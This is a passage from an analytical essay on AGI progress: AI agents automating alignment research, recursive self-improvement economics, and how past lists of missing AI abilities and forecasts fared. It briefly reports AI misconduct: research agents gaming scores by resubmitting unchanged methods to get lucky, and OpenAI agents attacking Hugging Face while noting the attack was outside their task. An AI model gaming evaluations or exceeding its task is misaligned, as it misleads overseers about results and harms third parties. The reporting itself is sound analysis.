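2. Five others each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test data.
3. The method trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests.
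4. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 scored 0.5. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any test at its starting level scored zero overall. This stopped the agents from improving results on one test at the expense of another.

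The best methods reduced all ten failures and also helped on a further test the agents never saw. But in the sycophancy runs that the researchers used to check their set-up, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The agents also relied heavily on known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one established approach.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. More surprisingly, agents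 did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts.

The experiment closest to the strong form of the claim used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already had some safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been training the model against the same kind of audit, which probably inflated the 65% score. Even so, an existing model did a useful part of the work on its successor.

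### Failures without a test

People had already chosen the ten failures and built the tests, so the agents only had to find solutions. Before an agent can work on an unknown failure, someone has to notice it, describe it, and devise a test that brings it out reliably without measuring something else. For example, before customers started asking Claudius for discounts in Anthropic's office shop, there was no score for resisting such requests that a research agent could have improved.

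Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards without a test. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, or building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test. The second idea seems more practical because it starts with a failure somebody has already seen, but it would still depend on people or luck to find that failure first.

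Time is another obstacle. An agent can run dozens of half-hour experiments in 48 hours, but only one that takes two days. An automated researcher would therefore have far fewer chances to learn from failures that appear only after days of work, like some of those in the simulated vending business.

Experts could see how the two rejected papers failed, but without a reliable test, an agent may also produce a solution that looks right and isn't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that people judge poorly, so humans and agents could both miss the same systematic error and become falsely confident.

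Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI research cut off from real-world use would lack a source of new problems. If he is right, agents that improve their successors would still need to work in shops and offices and with customers to find out what to improve, so the strong form of the claim would depend on the weak one.

### Does the process feed on itself?

Dario Amodei wrote in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown that month.

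Whether Amodei is right depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no human help. He is clearly right under the first definition. In June, Anthropic used the term to mean growth that needs no human help, and wrote that "we are not there yet".

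Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask a narrower question. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their main calculation, this happens if three numbers multiplied together come to more than 1:

- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. They estimate that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
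- The effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency. A tripling adds about 7 points.
- The effect of ability on research is how much more research gets done when models improve by one point.

The third number is the least certain. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point of ability would have to lead to at least one more, which requires this number to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A rough estimate based on engineers' reported productivity is 9%. At 9%, one extra point would eventually lead to about 0.6 of a further point (0.09 × 6.5), which would lead to 0.36, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and add up to about 2.5 points, including the first.

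The threshold moves a long way if the first number changes. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and their formula gives a different answer for each:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the main calculation) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

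At the fastest of these rates, the 9% estimate would already be enough. But the estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and such reports proved wrong in METR's trial of experienced developers. The calculation can't settle the question with current data. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough and think the loop has been getting stronger.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the 15% and 9% figures imply a factor of only about 1.7. He argues that agents still automate only short pieces of research, that each further improvement requires more resources, and that progress shows no sign of speeding up. Eth and Davidson (2025) had been more optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluding from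 the evidence on diminishing returns that feedback could overcome them once AI automates AI research.

In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. But Woodhouse says in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post written to accompany a campaign video, that the company has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Both statements can be true, because a recent doubling would not yet have lasted long enough to count as sustained.

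METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. The blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's analysis is the best evidence so far against Naam's claim that nothing has sped up, but outsiders can't check it because it uses private data and Anthropic's own index of ability.

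The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If the pace had risen from 10 points a year to 20, AI would account for 8 of the 20 points. The finding also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. In the calculation with the 9% estimate, AI multiplies the effect of each improvement by 2.5. That would be a large acceleration, but progress would still slow if staff and computing power stopped growing.

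Some forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines, and that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause. Mowshowitz thinks it somewhat less likely than not that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that some people treat this as the default.

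A feedback loop in which AI improves AI could also be strong without supplying a missing component. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Even then, the result could be a temporary "growth spurt" if AI speeds up some parts of the work but not others, much as faster coding helps a software team less and less if reviewing and testing take as long as before.

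Research judgement could be the bottleneck, though Dwarkesh Patel doubts it, according to the same blog post. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which models have suddenly become very good, where persistence and wide search find many easy gains. The experiment on ten known failures fits his view, but the two rejected papers fit the view that judgement is the bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended research rather than improving a well-defined score. The companies could measure this, which would show how far agents can get without better judgement.

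## Researchers' lists of missing abilities, and how past lists fared

People have made many lists of abilities they say AI systems lack, including research judgement, and some of these lists are now old enough to check. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who had tested GPT-4 early saw "sparks of AGI" in it. Others responded by describing what it still couldn't do.

### Two lists from the time of GPT-4

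In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) listed the weaknesses of that year's chatbots. They made up facts, had a limited ability to model the world, and had very little grasp of what people are thinking. They also struggled to reason through many steps, lacked deep creativity, and didn't direct themselves. He counted commonsense ethical reasoning as a surprising strength.

*The Limitations of GPT-4*, a forum post from the same period, is more useful in one respect, because it also guesses how hard each gap would be to close. It predicts that problems with hearing, speech and vision would largely disappear once developers trained models on more kinds of data. It treats two other gaps as fundamental. GPT-4 had a limited number of processing steps for each token, which limited slow, deliberate thought, and it learned nothing lasting from the problems it solved.

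The tests and trials of the past three years allow a rough verdict on each item.

| What GPT-4 lacked | State in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in many steps | Mostly solved | Models now solve research-level maths problems, though they still slip on some easy ones |
| Hearing and sight | Reduced | GPT-5 scored 6 and 4 out of 10 in the 2025 battery, where GPT-4 scored 0 for both |
| A model of the world | Reduced | Astra masters unfamiliar games, but the best models of 2025 barely beat chance at spotting impossible physical events |
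| Autonomy and steady goals | Reduced | Agents work alone for hours, but people still set research priorities |
| Combining known parts in new ways | Reduced | Astra finishes game levels that combine earlier lessons |
| Avoiding invented facts | Open | GPT-5 hallucinated on over 30% of very specific questions when it couldn't search |
| Original ideas | Open | Proving a known conjecture doesn't show that a model can choose a good question |
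| Lasting learning from experience | Open | The weights still stay fixed after training |
| Grasp of other people's thoughts | Unclear | Google DeepMind's researchers found too few good tests of social cognition |

The lists identified real gaps, since most of the items still cause trouble three years later. They were less accurate about how hard those gaps would be to close. The forum post lists the lack of slow thinking as possibly the most fundamental limitation of all, yet OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, less than a year later.

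Readers of the post had proposed letting the model think by writing intermediate steps, which is what reasoning models now do, but its writer answered that such a "detour over tokens" was fundamentally limited. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains in a passage quoted by Willison that developers rewarded models for answers that a program could check, mostly in maths and code, and the models learned to break problems into smaller calculations and to go back when an approach failed. This worked so well for its cost that it used up computing power meant for pretraining. The writer was therefore right that more pretraining alone wouldn't close the gap, but had rejected the method that would.

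Goertzel predicted more broadly that gradually improving language models was not a practical route to human-level AGI. Nobody can check this until somebody builds an AGI, but he did define which systems he meant. He included chatbots with extra training and outside tools, as long as the language model controlled the system, and excluded radically new designs. Today's reasoning models and agents fit his description. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* also notes that GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 keep the architecture of earlier language models. Goertzel therefore can't easily attribute their progress to a different kind of AI.

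Goertzel also called language models narrow systems whose range is so broad that users don't notice its edges. In his view, that range consists of tasks with examples on the internet. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved, with Claude's help, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians are still checking the proof. If it is correct, it may offer a test of Goertzel's idea, because it was not on the internet, although many other proofs were. Goertzel would have to specify how far a task must be from its nearest example before it counts as outside the range.

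### A weakness hidden by a strength

On ethics, Goertzel was probably right that these models could reason about right and wrong, but that ability doesn't always stop them from doing wrong. In July 2026, many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task, and carried on.

A chatbot in 2023 could hardly have shown this. It could give a good answer when asked whether breaking into a company was acceptable, but it had few opportunities to act against that answer. Researchers had to give models tools and hours of unsupervised work before they could see the gap between what models judge acceptable and what they do. AI safety researchers had warned about such behaviour long before, but neither 2023 list includes this particular failure. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim about early systems. It also suggests that current lists are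 incomplete, because people are still giving agents new kinds of work.

### The lists people make now

Among company leaders, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has given the most detailed list. In January 2026 he said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that AGI probably needs "one or two more big breakthroughs", which he expected in areas such as continual learning, memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He also wanted context windows that keep only what matters, as he thinks the brain does. He doesn't think language models are a dead end, and is sure that large models of this kind will be a key part of the final system.

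A month later he added consistency. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis pointed out that systems good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still fail at elementary maths, depending on the question's wording. Human experts don't usually fail at easier versions of problems in their own field.

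*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more specific about the flaws in existing remedies. Agents' memory, for instance, sits outside the model and is only weakly connected to its reasoning. Methods for continual learning assume that one task ends cleanly before the next begins, which seldom happens at work. The taxonomy also lists goal drift, in which an agent follows instructions at first but gradually loses track of its objective.

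Two forum posts offer shorter lists. *Real AGI*, from about the time of o1's release, lists reasoning, reflection on one's own thinking, autonomy and continuous learning. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from 2025, suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight. For their 2027 bet, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage instead agreed on ten tasks for an AI system. One is to write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations. Others are to write prize-winning books and screenplays, and to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

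| Missing ability | Who lists it |
|---|---|
| Learning that lasts after training | Hassabis, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps*, *Real AGI*, *35 Thoughts About AGI* |
| Memory | Hassabis, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps*, *35 Thoughts About AGI* |
| Planning and keeping to goals over long periods | Hassabis, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps*, *Real AGI* |
| Consistency, or knowing when it may be wrong | Hassabis, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps*, Marcus and Brundage |
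| Original ideas, insight or judgement | Hassabis, *35 Thoughts About AGI*, Marcus and Brundage |
| A model of the world | Hassabis, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps* |
| Reasoning | Hassabis, *Real AGI* |

Continual learning appears on more of these lists than any other ability. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because the researchers read each other's work and all study models with fixed weights.

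Another common complaint is that models need too much experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares a Florida teenager, who needs 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to get a licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. At 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, or 160,000 times as much practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the teenager has spent years watching traffic and walking around, and many of Waymo's miles came after its cars could already drive. Still, neither point seems likely to explain such a large difference.

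The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, who called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks the field is now returning to an age of research. But it also says there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Richard Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure that.

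In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that intelligence was no longer missing. His shorter list of what was missing, quoted by Raj, was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He reasons that the hardest school competition problems, which o3 was beginning to solve in December 2024, demand more intellectual ability than most jobs. He attributes progress since then in coding and other work to giving models the right knowledge, context and means of acting.

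Wang and Hassabis may partly be describing the same failures, since what people gain by continual learning is largely domain-specific know-how. Epoch AI's board game experiment suggests that giving a model this know-how in writing would not be enough to fix them. An experienced player's advice helped the models, but they still scored far below that player. So Wang is right that missing information explains part of the gap, but at least in that game it didn't explain all of it.

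*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests memory, learning, judgement and insight as missing abilities, but its writer admits that all four are debatable, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory. He concludes, "I dunno what's missing, but something is," and adds that it is getting harder to put into words. His view, which he reached by using the systems, is close to the claim that nobody can list the missing abilities in advance.

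### A steady list and a moving date

Hassabis, who has also forecast when AGI will arrive, named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses in January 2025, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his statements from that year. (Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal such as "launch in a new market" into steps, and those into smaller steps.) He later named world models and continual learning. In April 2026 he was still naming continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

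His dates changed much more than his list.

| When he spoke | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | about 4 years, possibly less | around 2030 or sooner |
| Later in 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in the last of these interviews, quoted in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Progress with agents is one reason for his confidence. But he had acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so the dates may not be pure forecasts.

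A gap can narrow a great deal and still be on the list, which would explain why the dates changed while the items stayed the same. At the start of 2025, for example, "reasoning" was a fair name for a general weakness. By 2026 it mostly meant surprising mistakes by systems that reason very well on other questions, which is nearly the same complaint as inconsistency. An item whose meaning shifts like this can stay on a list indefinitely.

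Other guesses about difficulty have been too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others. *Real AGI* argues that each missing ability should be fairly easy to add, compared with inventing language models, and counts anything within about five years as easy. This was right for reasoning but has yet to come true for learning, though the five years aren't up. One reader recalled that sceptics had expected models that handle both text and images to take more than five years, but such models were common within about two.

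The forum post on Hassabis proposes asking people to forecast each missing ability separately, and suggests that this might lead to later dates for AGI. For example, if AGI needs five abilities and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is about 3%. If one advance would deliver all five, the chance is 50%. The 3% figure is probably too low, since *The Limitations of GPT-4* suggests that the same innovations may solve several of the gaps it lists. Separate forecasts would still be useful, because people could check each one and learn which kinds of gap they tend to misjudge.

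### What a survey can establish

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (summarised in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

If the 475 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the true figure would probably lie within about 4 percentage points of 76%. That range covers only sampling error. Sceptics may also have been more willing to answer, and many respondents may have worked on other kinds of AI and had little experience with the newest models.

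The question's wording was also ambiguous. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and respondents could have counted them as either a current approach or a new one, so two researchers who expected the same future could have given opposite answers. The result shows that most respondents doubted that extending current approaches would be enough, but not what they thought was missing or whether they were right.

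Opinion also goes out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models, how opinion swung back in the second half of 2025, and how many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion. It adds that the systems became steadily more useful throughout. Voss's headline is a small example of outdated opinion. The article appeared in October 2026, but the forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date to 2034 in January, and his group, the AI Futures Project, has since shortened its timelines.

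A survey is most useful for checking whether a claimed consensus exists. The 76% of respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI are evidence against the claim that all experts expect it to. Researchers can learn more about what is missing from one well-designed experiment on continual learning than from several hundred opinions about it.

### Does the goal keep moving?

People who think AGI has arrived, or nearly has, often complain that critics change the test whenever a machine passes it, and there is some historical support for this. AI researchers used to call a problem "AI-complete" if they thought only a generally intelligent machine could solve it, and their examples included computer vision and understanding ordinary language. Language models now handle ordinary language very well, but few AI researchers today have concluded that AGI is here.

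The writer Robin Sloan dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. In *Winter Garden*, Sloan imagines showing the researchers behind GPT-3 the models of 2026 and asking what they think. They would surely be astonished, but that would be limited evidence of AGI, since a pocket calculator would have astonished people in 1950.

When a machine passes a test without general intelligence, the usual reply is that the test was too easy. Whether that's a fair answer or an excuse depends on what the critic claimed beforehand. A critic who claimed that any AGI would pass can accept the machine's success and ask for more, but one who claimed that only an AGI could pass has to accept that the machine is an AGI or admit a mistake. Calling a problem "AI-complete" was a claim of the second kind, and for language it now looks mistaken. ARC Prize announced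 before any model did well at ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, so it isn't changing its standard by designing another test.

Some complaints haven't changed. When GPT-4 came out, Marcus objected that there was "no way of anticipating" which problems it would solve. Three years later Hassabis, who is far more optimistic about the technology, made much the same point about consistency. The meaning of AGI has changed more than this complaint. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning "has slipped" since.

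Other tests require more than most people could do. Readers of the bet between Marcus and Brundage objected that hardly any human could write a Pulitzer-quality book or make a Nobel-quality discovery, so those tasks would show something beyond ordinary general intelligence. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". In the January 2025 interview, he had asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. This test fits his own definition, which requires every human cognitive ability, including those of the best scientists. But it requires much more than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is a well-educated adult.

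The Einstein Test would also be hard to run. Every current model was trained on texts about relativity, so someone would have to train a new one only on texts written before the theory. There are far fewer of those, so if the model failed, the cause might be a lack of data rather than a lack of creativity.

Marcus and Brundage at least wrote down their tasks, a deadline and a panel of judges in advance, which makes it harder for them to change the terms later. One reader pointed out that a system might still succeed once by luck and never again. Another suggested a more modest test, in which a person tells the system that an answer is wrong and explains why, and the system must then answer a whole new class of questions correctly. Most adults could pass that test on a familiar subject. A current model might pass it too, but only while the explanation remained in its context window.
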